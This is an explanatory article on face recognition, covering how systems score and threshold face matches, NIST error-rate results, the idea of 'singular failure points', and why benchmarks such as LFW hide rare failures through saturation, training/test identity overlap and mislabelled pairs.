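# Singular failure points of face recognition algorithms and benchmarks that target them

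## How a face recognition system decides and how its accuracy is scored

Face recognition is the task of deciding whose face an image shows. It is used to unlock phones, board airline passengers and search police collections of arrest photographs. It differs from face analysis, which includes tasks such as estimating a person's age without identifying them. The best recognition algorithms often make far fewer than one mistake per hundred on standard tests, but they can still fail sharply on a particular pose, image condition or person. Richa Singh and colleagues called such weaknesses "singular points" in 2020 and asked for databases and test protocols built to find them. Where such failures can go unnoticed depends on how the system processes a photograph and how testers count its mistakes.

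### From photograph to decision

Take a traveller at an airport gate, where a camera photographs her and software compares the result with her passport portrait.

The software first searches the picture for faces and draws a box around each one. If it finds no face, it has nothing to compare, and the traveller gets no match. Testers have to decide how to handle such images, and leaving them out makes an algorithm look better than the traveller will find it. Boxing the wrong face is worse in a way, because every later step then runs normally on a bystander's face.

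Alignment comes next. A small model locates landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and the software rotates, scales and crops the picture to move those points to standard positions. The model misplaces landmarks when the head turns far to one side or a hand covers the mouth. The crop is then tilted or off-centre, unlike most of the pictures used to train the next network, and two pictures of the same person usually get too low a similarity score.

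A neural network now turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512 of them) arranged so that images of one person lie close together. The software does the same with the passport portrait and compares the two lists. The similarity score is often the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system declares a match and the gate opens.

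The embedding step can mistakenly place two photographs of the traveller far apart, or place her close to a stranger. According to *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), failures to match one person's photographs depend strongly on image quality, whereas false matches come mainly from anatomical likeness and occur in pristine photographs too.

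Developers choose their own scales for scores. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a slide deck last updated in December 2025, gives examples running from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000. A threshold therefore applies to only one algorithm, and often to only one version of it. Scores are also not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the two photographs show the same person. The final answer does not show which step went wrong. A traveller may be wrongly rejected because of the camera, the detector, the landmarks or the embedding, and NIST complains that press coverage often fails to identify the component at fault.

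Training is what gives embeddings their useful spacing. The developer feeds the network a large collection of labelled photographs and gives each person in it a reference direction, which training adjusts along with the network. ArcFace, a widely used training rule that Jiankang Deng and colleagues published in 2019, takes the angle θ between a photograph's embedding and its own person's direction and adds a fixed margin m to it before comparing it with the angles to everybody else's directions. For a photograph of person y, the quantity that training tries to make small is

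loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

where s is a scaling constant and j runs over the other people. The margin works as a handicap. A photograph only slightly nearer to its own direction than to a stranger's still incurs a large loss, so training keeps pulling it inward and pushing it away from the others. Afterwards the developer discards the reference directions and keeps the network, in the hope that the same spacing will hold for people outside the training set. Mostly it does. There is least reason to expect it for faces and image conditions that the training photographs hardly contained.

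### Counting the errors

The traveller's case is verification (1:1), in which the system checks one face against one claimed identity. In identification (1:N), the system compares one face with a gallery of N enrolled faces, without any claim about who the person is.

Testers score verification with two sorts of image pair. A genuine pair shows the same person twice, and an impostor pair shows two different people. For a threshold T, the two error rates are:

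FNMR = (genuine pairs scoring below T) / (all genuine pairs)

FMR = (impostor pairs scoring at or above T) / (all impostor pairs)

FNMR stands for false non-match rate and FMR for false match rate. Some papers write "false accept rate" for the latter.

Some invented scores show how the two trade off against each other. Suppose ten genuine pairs score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.31, and ten impostor pairs score 0.52, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.27, 0.21, 0.16, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02.

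| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | FNMR | Impostor pairs accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.60 removes both false matches and adds two false non-matches. Plain accuracy, the share of all twenty pairs that the system classifies correctly, is 85% at 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, so it does not show this trade-off. The genuine pair at 0.31 scores below four of the impostor pairs, so any threshold that accepts it also accepts those four. This pair adds at most ten percentage points to the FNMR, but the system fails completely for the person in the photographs.

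Operators usually decide how many false matches they can tolerate and set the threshold accordingly. NIST points out that the system then applies this threshold to everyone, because it usually cannot adjust itself according to who is in the photograph. If a certain kind of face or image tends to produce higher or lower scores than others, the error rates for that group will differ from the ones the operator planned for.

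### Why large galleries produce more false matches

A 1:N search gives a false match many chances to happen. Consider a person who is not in the gallery at all, and suppose that every comparison has the same FMR and that the comparisons are independent of each other. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR, and all N avoid it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

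1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR while that product stays small. With an FMR of one in a million, a gallery of 1,000 faces gives a false match in 0.1% of such searches, a gallery of 100,000 in 9.5%, and a gallery of a million in 63%. At 12 million a false match is practically certain. A threshold that is strict enough for a passport gate can be useless for a national database.

The two errors have different names in identification. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person at or above that threshold.

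The formula extends to galleries where some people are easier to confuse than others. If n_j members of group j are in the gallery, and FMR_ij is the rate at which groups i and j falsely match, the same reasoning gives, for a searcher from group i,

FPIR_i = 1 − Π_j (1 − FMR_ij)^(n_j)

NIST gives a simplified example in which the gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Comparing two different women produces a false match once in 100,000 comparisons, comparing two different men once in 10 million, and comparing a woman with a man never. A search for an unenrolled woman then returns a false match 18% of the time (20% by the N × FMR shortcut), compared with 0.8% for an unenrolled man, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

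The formula's weak point is its assumption that the N comparisons in a search are independent. They all share the same search photograph, and if its embedding is close to those of many strangers, the false matches occur together. Suppose the average FMR is one in a million, but 1% of people account for all of it, each with an FMR of one in 10,000. In a gallery of 10,000, the formula predicts a false match in 1.0% of searches. The true overall figure is lower, at 0.63%, but all of those false matches come from the same 1% of people, who trigger one in 63% of their searches.

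The model also fails for some algorithms. NIST warns that not every 1:N algorithm runs N separate comparisons and sorts the results. Some developers adjust each score based on the other scores in the gallery. Others build a graph or index for the search to step through, and false positives may then hardly increase with N. Only separate 1:N tests can measure the error rates of these algorithms.

Police investigators have often searched without the threshold assumed above, with the system set to return a fixed number of the most similar faces for a human to review. Every search for an unenrolled person then returns a full list of wrong candidates, so the FPIR is 1 and the reviewer has to rule out every one.

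### Public test sets and NIST's evaluation

Researchers mostly test on public image sets. The best known is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which Gary Huang and colleagues released in 2007 with about 13,000 news photographs of public figures. Its standard test measures overall accuracy on 6,000 pairs, half genuine and half impostor. Leading algorithms have long scored above 99%. Anyone can download the images, which makes results easy to reproduce but also lets developers tune their algorithms to the test. With 3,000 impostor pairs, the smallest nonzero false match rate LFW can measure is one in 3,000, hundreds of times higher than the one-in-a-million rates that matter to border agencies.

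NIST runs the other kind of test, in which developers submit compiled software and NIST runs it as a black box, through a fixed programming interface, on images the developers never see. This continuing evaluation was long known as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). NIST has since split it into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers identity, and FATE, which covers face analysis. For each algorithm, NIST finds the threshold that produces a chosen FMR and reports the FNMR at that threshold, so that algorithms with incompatible score scales can be compared.

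NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) required developers to show high accuracy in the 1:1 track before entering the 1:N track. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reported in October that new entrants must now meet a minimum standard of 1:1 performance. The 1:N tables therefore cover more capable algorithms than the market as a whole.

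### The best current error rates

The figures below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by Neurotechnology, a competing vendor, that reports NIST's tables as of 19 October 2026. The median is the middle result among developers, counting one algorithm per developer.

| Images compared | FMR that fixes the threshold | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
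| Mugshots taken 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa portrait with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Mugshots and visa portraits are posed, frontal and mostly of high quality. Officers take the border photographs with webcams, under time pressure and in uneven light. Unattended machines take the kiosk photographs. Many of these show a face tilted downward, and some are partly cropped or have other people in the background. NIST also tests pairs of photographs whose head angles differ by 45 degrees or more.

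The best figure in each row may belong to a different developer, so no single algorithm necessarily achieves every figure in the column. The gap between leader and median matters to buyers, since a customer who reads about the leading algorithm may well buy one from the middle of the table. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that when Iris ID first entered the evaluation, it placed 112th of more than 350 algorithms on the border-image test, with an FNMR of 1.08%. That is about four times the error rate of October's leader, but still far better than October's median.

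The choice of impostor pairs also affects these numbers. All five tests compare only strangers of the same sex. Strangers who resemble each other score higher, so holding the FMR at its target requires a stricter threshold, which rejects more genuine pairs. A test that pairs strangers at random can therefore yield a lower FNMR at the same nominal FMR even if the algorithm is no better.

For identification, the 2026 announcements give rankings but few numbers. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, stated in August that it came first in every mugshot search, including one against a gallery of 12 million, and that it had cut its errors in searches of border images by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it published no error rates. Also in August, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) described the gaps between vendors as narrowing.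 Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* gives an error rate with its threshold, but the figure dates from March 2023, when the best algorithm searching 12 million mugshots missed 0.12% of enrolled people at an FPIR of 0.3%. The best current miss rate is probably somewhat lower.

If the independence formula held for that search, an FPIR of 0.3% over 12 million faces would require an FMR of about one in four billion, thousands of times stricter than any threshold in the 1:1 table. The search loses few genuine matches even at such a strict threshold, which shows how well the best embeddings separate people when both pictures are mugshots. When an investigator reviews the top candidates without a threshold, NIST expects the miss rate to be close to zero except where the photograph is poor or the face has aged.

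## What a singular failure point is

*On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) reviews how disguises, masks, doctored images and demographic bias undermine face recognition. It defines a robust algorithm as one that can handle variations in its input. A variation is any change in an image or in someone's appearance that leaves the person's identity the same, such as blur, a turned head or new glasses.

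One classification sorts variations by intent. An attacker who wears a disguise or alters an image file produces an intentional variation. Unintentional variations include those caused by a scarf worn against the cold or surgery to treat a facial disease. Ethnicity and gender are also classed as unintentional variations, which fits badly, because ethnicity, for example, is a difference between people and does not change between a traveller's passport photo and her arrival at the gate.

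The paper introduces the idea of a singular point in its opening figure, which shows three people as three classes, the boundaries a model has learned between them, and a few crosses in the gaps. The crosses mark vulnerable points, which the caption attributes to "singularities between the boundaries". The closing discussion uses "singularity" differently, to mean that models do very well on the kinds of variation they have seen but generalise poorly to those they have not. An attacker can exploit this, and it can also bias decisions unintentionally.

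The article ends by calling for databases and protocols that identify singular points, but it doesn't define such a point or give a protocol for finding one. It also doesn't use "singularity" in the mathematical sense of a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. A network that fails on a photograph still produces an ordinary list of numbers, and the similarity score may change smoothly around that photograph. Only the yes-or-no decision changes abruptly, and it does so everywhere along the decision boundary. Anyone building the benchmark therefore has to decide what counts as a singular point.

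### Boundaries, conditions and people

"Singular failure point" could mean an image close to a decision boundary, a range of conditions in which the algorithm often fails, or a person or group for whom it often fails.

The figure suggests that failure points lie near the boundary, and good evidence supports this for classifiers of ordinary objects. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels. They then measured the share of these versions, including the original, that a network classified correctly. They call an image weak if this share, its "neighbor accuracy", falls below a cut-off such as 75%. One photograph of a bird was classified as an airplane, a cat or a dog depending on the rotation, while another was classified correctly under the same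 rotations. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the weak images were concentrated near the boundaries between classes.

Those classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes, as the model in Singh's figure does. A passport gate has no such list, and its network was probably not trained on photos of the traveller. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017), a paper on training face networks, describes recognition as a classification problem when everyone in the test also appeared in training. Otherwise, the network has to learn a measure of distance that works for people who were not in the training data.

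In a system that compares embeddings with a threshold, the decision boundary separates pairs of photographs that reach the threshold from pairs that do not, rather than one person from another. A single photograph therefore has no position relative to the boundary. The boundary also moves whenever the operator changes the threshold, even with the same photographs and network, so closeness to it is a poor sign of a weakness in the algorithm.

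A better translation uses the ideal that Liu and colleagues set for embeddings, in which the largest distance between two images of one person is smaller than the smallest distance between images of two different people. If this held for all images, a single threshold could classify every pair correctly. The ideal fails wherever a genuine pair scores below an impostor pair, as the pair at 0.31 did in the previous section's invented scores.

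Badly degraded photographs form a cluster of their own rather than falling in the gaps between people. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) took 10,000 faces, degraded a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation or occlusion, and grouped all the embeddings by similarity. The cluster of degraded faces was far from the real people and more than a hundred times larger than any other, even though its blurred, dark and half-covered faces look nothing alike. This explains two familiar errors. A clear and a blurred photograph of the same person lie far apart and fail to match, while blurred photographs of two strangers lie close together and match falsely, whether or not the strangers resemble each other.

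These faces share a condition that a tester can look for. *FaceMoE* (2026), which presents a network for low-resolution faces, lists five situations that consistently led to errors on a difficult test set called BRIAR, including extreme viewing angles and heavy occlusion by masks, caps or scarves. Research on image classifiers defines the idea more exactly. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a set of images that are united by a human-understandable concept and on which a model performs much worse than on the rest of the data. An example in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) is "tennis rackets without people". The uniting concept matters because any set of misclassified images has a high error rate, but knowing only that such a set exists doesn't help a tester predict the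 next failure. A tester who knows that scarves cause errors can photograph more people in scarves.

Failures can also affect the same person in every condition. In the previous section's example, 1% of people accounted for all false matches, and better cameras would not have helped them. The same can be true of a group that rarely appeared in the training photographs. Many real failures probably depend on both the person and the condition, as when a network handles profile views well for most people but badly for some.

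A singular failure point is a specific input or condition on which an otherwise accurate algorithm fails sharply. For simplicity, the condition includes who is in the picture. A failure region is a connected range of such conditions, for example all head angles beyond 60 degrees in dim light.

### Average, conditional and worst-case risk

Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, put the matter in terms of risk, which here means the expected rate of error. Let c be the condition of a test pair, such as "one photograph frontal, the other in profile, both in low light". With the threshold fixed, and in slightly simplified notation:

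conditional risk: R(c) = probability that the system gets a pair wrong, given condition c

average risk: R_avg = E_c[ R(c) ] = Σ_c p(c) · R(c)

worst-case risk: R_max = max R(c), taken over all c in C

Here p(c) is the share of test pairs in condition c, and C is the set of conditions that the tester allows. The average weights each condition by its share, so common conditions dominate it. *Representation Matters* (2021) splits average risk over groups of people in the same way.

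For face recognition, testers should compute these risks separately for genuine and impostor pairs, so that R(c) becomes the FNMR for genuine pairs and the FMR for impostor pairs within condition c. They should also use the same threshold for all conditions, as an operator would, because choosing a separate threshold for each condition can hide a failure.

Suppose a test has 6,000 pairs, as LFW does, and 12 of them show a rare condition. If a system gets all 12 wrong and everything else right, its average risk is 12/6,000, or 0.2%, so its accuracy is 99.8%. Its worst-case risk is 100%. If all 12 are genuine pairs, the FNMR over the test's 3,000 genuine pairs is only 0.4%.

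More generally, the errors within a condition cannot outnumber the errors in the whole test, so p(c) · R(c) ≤ R_avg, and therefore

R(c) ≤ R_avg / p(c)

For a system with 99.8% accuracy on 6,000 pairs, this gives the following limits.

| Test pairs in the condition | Share of the test | Highest possible error rate in the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 2% |
| 60 | 1% | 20% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 100% |

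A high average accuracy is good evidence that a system handles common conditions, but not that it handles a condition whose share of the test is no larger than the overall error rate, because the system could fail on every pair in that condition and still get the same average. If the condition is common where the system operates, the published accuracy can be far too high. For example, if the system fails on all of these pairs and no others, and they make up a fifth of the pairs at a badly lit gate, its accuracy there would be 80%.

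Gaps between average and worst-case performance occur in practice. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy was 94.8% overall but 41.1% in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender. The smallest group, blond men, supplied 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Classifying hair colour is face analysis rather than recognition, so the result does not show how often recognition systems have such gaps. For recognition, Ruiz and colleagues report that a network with 99.1% accuracy on LFW verified only 36% of synthetic pairs when a search procedure chose the faces.

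Sagawa and colleagues also point out that the worst-case risk over separate groups equals the worst-case risk over all mixtures of them, because the risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks. R_max is therefore a ceiling on the error rate for any mix of travellers whose conditions are all in C.

The maximum has a defect of its own, which is that one freak image can determine it. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, therefore looked at the share of small changes to an image that cause an error, where a strict worst-case test asks only if any change does. For an image x with correct label y, a model h and a random change δ, they count x as a failure only if

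P_δ[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ

where ρ is a tolerance, for example 0.01. Suppose a tester makes 100 slightly altered versions of Anna's photograph and 100 of Ben's, and the system fails on one of Anna's and 80 of Ben's. The strict test fails both photographs, while a tolerance of 0.05 fails only Ben's. (The 75% cut-off that Zhong and colleagues use amounts to nearly the same rule with ρ at 0.25.) Robey and colleagues worked with digits and small pictures of objects, but nothing in the rule prevents its use on faces. Ben's photograph probably sits inside a failure region, and Anna's probably does not.

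### Hard cases and singular failures

A sceptic may reasonably ask what the new term "singular failure point" adds, since every system has hard cases. The worst-case risk can never be lower than the average, so any algorithm that makes errors will have a condition in which it performs worst, as will any border officer. Finding that condition is therefore not a discovery.

This is correct, but it assumes that we can tell which cases are hard without looking at what the algorithm got wrong, and often we cannot. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) compares easy and difficult pairs from 2007 and 2025, and defines the difficult ones as those that the best models of the time struggled with. Under that definition, saying that a model failed because the pair was hard does not explain the failure. Singh and colleagues do not address this objection. Answering it requires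 an independent way to distinguish a singular failure from ordinary difficulty. Four properties are worth trying: sharpness, repeatability, plausibility in use, and whether people can still recognise the face.

**Sharpness.** The error rate in the condition should be far above the algorithm's usual rate. This criterion does not also require a sudden jump as the condition changes, because a threshold can create one even when scores change gradually. For example, if genuine scores fall steadily as the head turns, with a normal spread of 0.02 around their mean, and the threshold is 0.40, the error rate rises sharply as the mean passes 0.40.

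| Head angle | Mean genuine score | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 50° | 0.46 | 0.1% |
| 55° | 0.42 | 16% |
| 60° | 0.38 | 84% |
| 65° | 0.34 | 99.9% |

The mean score drops by the same 0.04 at each step, yet within 15 degrees the system goes from almost never failing to almost always failing. This counts as a sharp failure because travellers are affected whatever the cause, but no part of the network stops working at 57 degrees. A sudden drop in the scores would be more informative, because it could point to a particular fault, such as a landmark model failing to locate one eye. Readers can distinguish the two cases only if testers publish scores as well as error rates.

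A singular failure point should be **repeatable**, meaning that new photographs taken in the same condition also fail. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A search for errors returns only the other 10%, so the model appears to fail on all such images. The same could happen with profile views or headscarves. To avoid this mistake, one can describe the condition first and then measure the error rate on pairs that were not used to find it, with a sample larger than twelve.

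Repeated failure on the same photographs is weaker evidence of a singular failure point. *DeepID3* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2015) reports 12 LFW pairs that four successive versions of the system all got wrong, but these pairs have no condition in common. Nine showed different people, most of whom looked alike or had something covering the face. Of the three pairs labelled as the same person, one had a large age gap and another showed an actress in very different make-up. The third was mislabelled and actually showed two different people, so the algorithms were right. Overall accuracy would be the same if all 12 errors had come from a single condition under which the algorithms always fail.

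Wrong labels account for a large share of the errors that remain at this level. *Targeting Ultimate Accuracy* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reports that a system developed at Baidu misclassified only 14 of the 6,000 pairs, and that five of those 14 had the wrong label. The dataset's page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, lists six mislabelled pairs and leaves them uncorrected to keep new results comparable with old ones, so an algorithm that judged every pair correctly would score 99.9%. A person should therefore look at the misclassified pairs before anyone declares a singular failure on a handful of them.

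**Plausibility in use.** The worst-case risk depends heavily on which conditions the tester allows. If C includes a pitch-dark room, every ordinary camera system has a worst-case risk close to 100%, so the figure no longer distinguishes between algorithms. Sagawa and colleagues warn of the same problem in training, where too broad a set produces models optimized for implausible situations. Ruiz and colleagues aim for "plausible scenes that might be rare", which seems the right standard. Rare conditions still matter at scale. At an airport that handles 100,000 travellers a day, a condition that affects 0.2% of them affects 200 people a day.

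Testers should judge intentional variations by the resources and access an attack would require, rather than by how often the variations occur. No camera produces pixel noise designed to fool a particular network, but an attacker who gains from such noise can produce it at will.

**Recognition by people.** If people can match the two photographs, the information needed is in them and the algorithm has failed to use it. This is the best available reply to a sceptic who doubts that the algorithm is at fault. People's failure to match a pair is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because an algorithm may still be able to match it. Kim and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which one algorithm was more accurate than thousands of customs inspectors on straightforward comparisons.

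Deng and colleagues offer an automatic substitute for human judgement, which scores a face by how far its embedding lies from the centre of the cluster of spoiled faces. Images with low scores are hard for people too. But the score comes from the recognition network itself, so a clear face that the network handles badly could score low and be treated as unrecognisable. This would hide a failure that a benchmark should expose. Human judgements take longer to collect, but they don't depend on the network.

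When a face is too blurred for anyone to recognise, a system that rejects a genuine pair has met ordinary difficulty, but one that accepts two strangers as the same person has a real fault, because it could have declined to decide. Deng and colleagues had their system return "unsure" when either face had a low score, and in one test they treated all such pairs as non-matches. This cut the error rate by 58% at an FMR of one in 100,000.

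A claim of a singular failure requires a high error rate that repeats on new photographs. Whether the condition is plausible depends on the use, since a head angle that never occurs at a passport desk may be routine for a ceiling camera. Checking whether people can recognize the face helps show whether the algorithm or the photograph is at fault. The example of the actress in different make-up suggests a singular failure but doesn't establish one. To do that, a tester would have to photograph many other people with and without heavy make-up and measure how often the system fails to match them.

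## Why standard test sets miss these failures

An average score can hide a rare failure even in a well-made test. Test sets often make this worse, because the researchers' choice of people, photographs and pairs can exclude the failing cases or leave too few to notice.

### Saturation

By 2015 several systems scored above 99% on LFW, including one from the Chinese company Megvii. Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015) reported in *Naive-Deep Face Recognition* that Megvii's system classified 99.50% of the pairs correctly, which they considered better than human performance. They also tested it on their own Chinese ID benchmark, which imitates a security check. At an FMR of one in 100,000, the system accepted only 66% of genuine pairs, an FNMR of 34%.

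These tests differ in at least two ways, the threshold and the photographs. LFW has too few impostor pairs to measure an FMR of one in 100,000, and its accuracy figure depends on a far more lenient threshold. Megvii trained the system on web pictures of celebrities but collected the benchmark's photographs offline, and many of the pairs show one person at different ages. Zhou and colleagues changed both at once, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed. People could judge about 90% of the failed cases correctly, so most of the failures were not due to photographs that were impossible to judge.

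Megvii's system made 30 errors on LFW. Zhou and colleagues sorted these into "easy cases", which they expected better training to fix, and "hard cases", which involved large differences in pose, heavy make-up, glasses or other occlusion. They remarked that only someone who has seen *The Hours* would know that the brown-haired Virginia Woolf in the film is Nicole Kidman. They put a reasonable upper limit for accuracy on LFW at about 99.7%, which implies roughly 12 easy cases and 18 hard ones. The Baidu system described in the previous section passed that limit in the same year, with 14 errors, so at least some of the hard cases were probably hard only for Megvii's system.

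When algorithms classify almost every pair correctly, the score barely distinguishes them. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, trained the same network on the same photographs with six well-known training methods. The LFW scores ranged from 99.75% to 99.83%, a difference of five pairs in a test that contains six mislabelled pairs. The methods' average scores over LFW and four harder sets differed by at most 0.17 percentage points. Adding the embedding of each photograph's mirror image raised a method's average by up to 0.11 points, so a published lead of that size may be unrelated to the training method.

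Versions of the same six methods scored between 61% and 67% on TALFW, a set of LFW photographs with noise added to mislead face recognition networks. This weakness was not visible in their LFW scores.

### Small galleries and random strangers

Most early tests also contained too few strangers. In 2016, researchers at the University of Washington launched the MegaFace Challenge, which required algorithms to find the right person among a million "distractor" photographs from Flickr. IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Faces Challenge Even the Best Facial Recognition Algorithms* reported that the accuracy of Google's FaceNet dropped from near-perfect on small sets to 75%. Other leading algorithms fell from above 90% to below 60%, and some found the right person only 35% of the time.

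As with false matches, every extra stranger in the gallery is another chance for the system to go wrong. If one stranger in 100,000 would outscore the traveller's own portrait, her portrait ranks first 99% of the time in a gallery of 1,000 but almost never in a gallery of a million. A test with a small gallery usually misses this weakness because the gallery contains none of those strangers.

Error rates in large galleries have fallen a great deal since then. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that the best algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, had an error rate of 0.07% in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots. This result isn't directly comparable to MegaFace's, because mugshots are posed, unlike the Flickr photographs in MegaFace. But it does show that the best algorithms can now search a gallery of millions accurately when the pictures are good.

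Choosing impostor pairs at random can also make a test miss these failures, even in 1:1 tests. LFW uses random impostor pairs, and two random strangers usually look nothing alike. If one pair of strangers in 100,000 is confusable, a test with 3,000 random pairs has a 97% chance of containing none.

Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) give a measured example in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, although they did not compare random pairs with deliberately hard ones. They compared a network's impostor scores for people in its training data with its scores for people outside it. The two groups' scores agreed to within 0.001 at the median and at the 99.9th percentile. However, the score that only one impostor pair in a million exceeded was 0.31 for people in the training data and 0.53 for the others. A few thousand random pairs would have shown no difference between the groups, yet an operator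 who wants an FMR of one in a million would need a very different threshold for each.

Making more pairs from the same people helps less than the number of pairs suggests. IJB-C, a widely used test set with 3,531 people, specifies 15.6 million impostor comparisons, but each person appears in thousands of them. Dai and colleagues repeatedly resampled the people and measured how much the estimated FMR varied. At an FMR of one in a million, the 15.6 million comparisons were equivalent to only about 2.7 million independent ones, enough for about three independent false matches. Common rules of thumb set the minimum at 10 or 30. A published FNMR at that setting therefore depends on a few easily confused people. NIST covers twins, the most easily confused people, in a separate report by Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022).

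### People the network already knows

A test should show how an algorithm handles people it has never seen, because the people it meets in use probably weren't in its training data. But researchers collect many training and test sets from the web, and the same celebrities appear in both. Wu and colleagues measured this overlap between LFW and MS1MV2, a popular training set of about 85,000 people. They used a separate network to find the two closest training photographs for each of LFW's 12,000 test images, and human annotators checked all 24,000 pairs. They found that 2,009 of the people in the test images (46.93%) were also in the training set, and that 384 photographs were identical or nearly identical.

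To measure the effect of this overlap, the researchers trained each of the six methods twice, once without the people from LFW and once with them. For the version without them, they removed every label that belonged to someone in LFW. For the version with them, they removed the same number of unrelated labels at random, then merged duplicate labels for the shared people, which left slightly fewer labels than in the first version. They tested the trained models on LFW and on four harder test sets with the same people. The averages in the table here are calculated from all six methods, because the paper's own row of averages repeats the figures for a single method.

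| Test set | What makes it harder than LFW | Accuracy without overlap | Accuracy with overlap | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | – | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.00 |
| CALFW | Age gaps | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.07 |
| CPLFW | Differences in pose | 93.0% | 93.1% | 0.14 |
| MLFW | Artificial masks | 89.5% | 90.2% | 0.63 |
| TALFW | Noise that misleads networks | 63.4% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

Measured in percentage points, the benefit of overlap grows dramatically as tests get harder, as Wu and colleagues conclude, but harder tests also have more errors to remove. As a share of the errors, overlap removed about 2% on the age and pose sets, 6% on the mask set and 3% on the noise set. When Wu and colleagues also trained each method on the overlapping people with the original labels, which split some people across several folders, the overlap gave no consistent advantage on LFW and its age and pose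 versions.

Dai and colleagues found a much larger effect at strict thresholds. They trained a network on WebFace42M, which covers about two million people, and tested it on MS1MV3, a cleaned dataset related to MS1MV2. In an audit, they flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 as probably present in WebFace42M. They removed those people from the test, merged duplicate labels among the rest and measured the same network's error rates again.

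| FMR that fixes the threshold | FNMR for everyone | FNMR after removing overlap | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

Removing people who appear in the training data from a test set raises the false non-match rate (FNMR) for two reasons. First, the network is worse at matching two photographs of a person it was not trained on, which alone would multiply the FNMR by about 3.4 at the strictest setting. Second, training separates the embeddings of people in the training data, which removes the highest impostor scores and makes a low threshold look safe. Without those people, the threshold for a false match rate of one in a million rises from 0.34 to 0.53, which multiplies the FNMR by another four.

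This result is better evidence that the error rate rises than of how much it rises. Removing the same number of people at random barely changed the error rate, so the size of the remaining group can't explain the increase. But people missing from a training set of two million may also be more obscure, with worse photographs or more labelling mistakes. The cleaning removed duplicate labels only when their photographs matched with a score above 0.70, so some of the "strangers" who scored between 0.53 and 0.70 may be one person under two names, which would push the threshold too high. MS1MV3 is also an extreme case. The same team estimated that about 10% of the people in IJB-C were in WebFace42M, although WebFace42M's creators had described a procedure for removing them.

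### Wrong labels

Wrong labels cap LFW scores at 99.9%, and they can also give a system credit for an error. If a test wrongly labels two people as the same person, it counts a system's false match between them as correct.

Strict thresholds make the problem far worse. At least one photograph in MS1MV3 appears under two names. The test treats the two copies as an impostor pair, which gets a perfect score of 1. At an FMR of one in 10 million, Dai and colleagues' network appeared to reject 72.11% of genuine pairs. After they merged labels that seemed to belong to the same person, the figure fell to 3.61%.

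Surprisingly few wrong labels caused this. The 93,431 labels in the set form about 4.4 billion pairs, and the cleaning linked 2,357 of those pairs, or one in about 1.9 million. That is more than five times the share of impostor pairs allowed to match at an FMR of one in 10 million. To stay within that limit, the test had to set a threshold so high that it rejected most genuine pairs too. At that threshold, the FNMR reflects the labels more than the algorithm, and a real failure, such as one on profile views, would be hidden among the failures caused by wrong labels.

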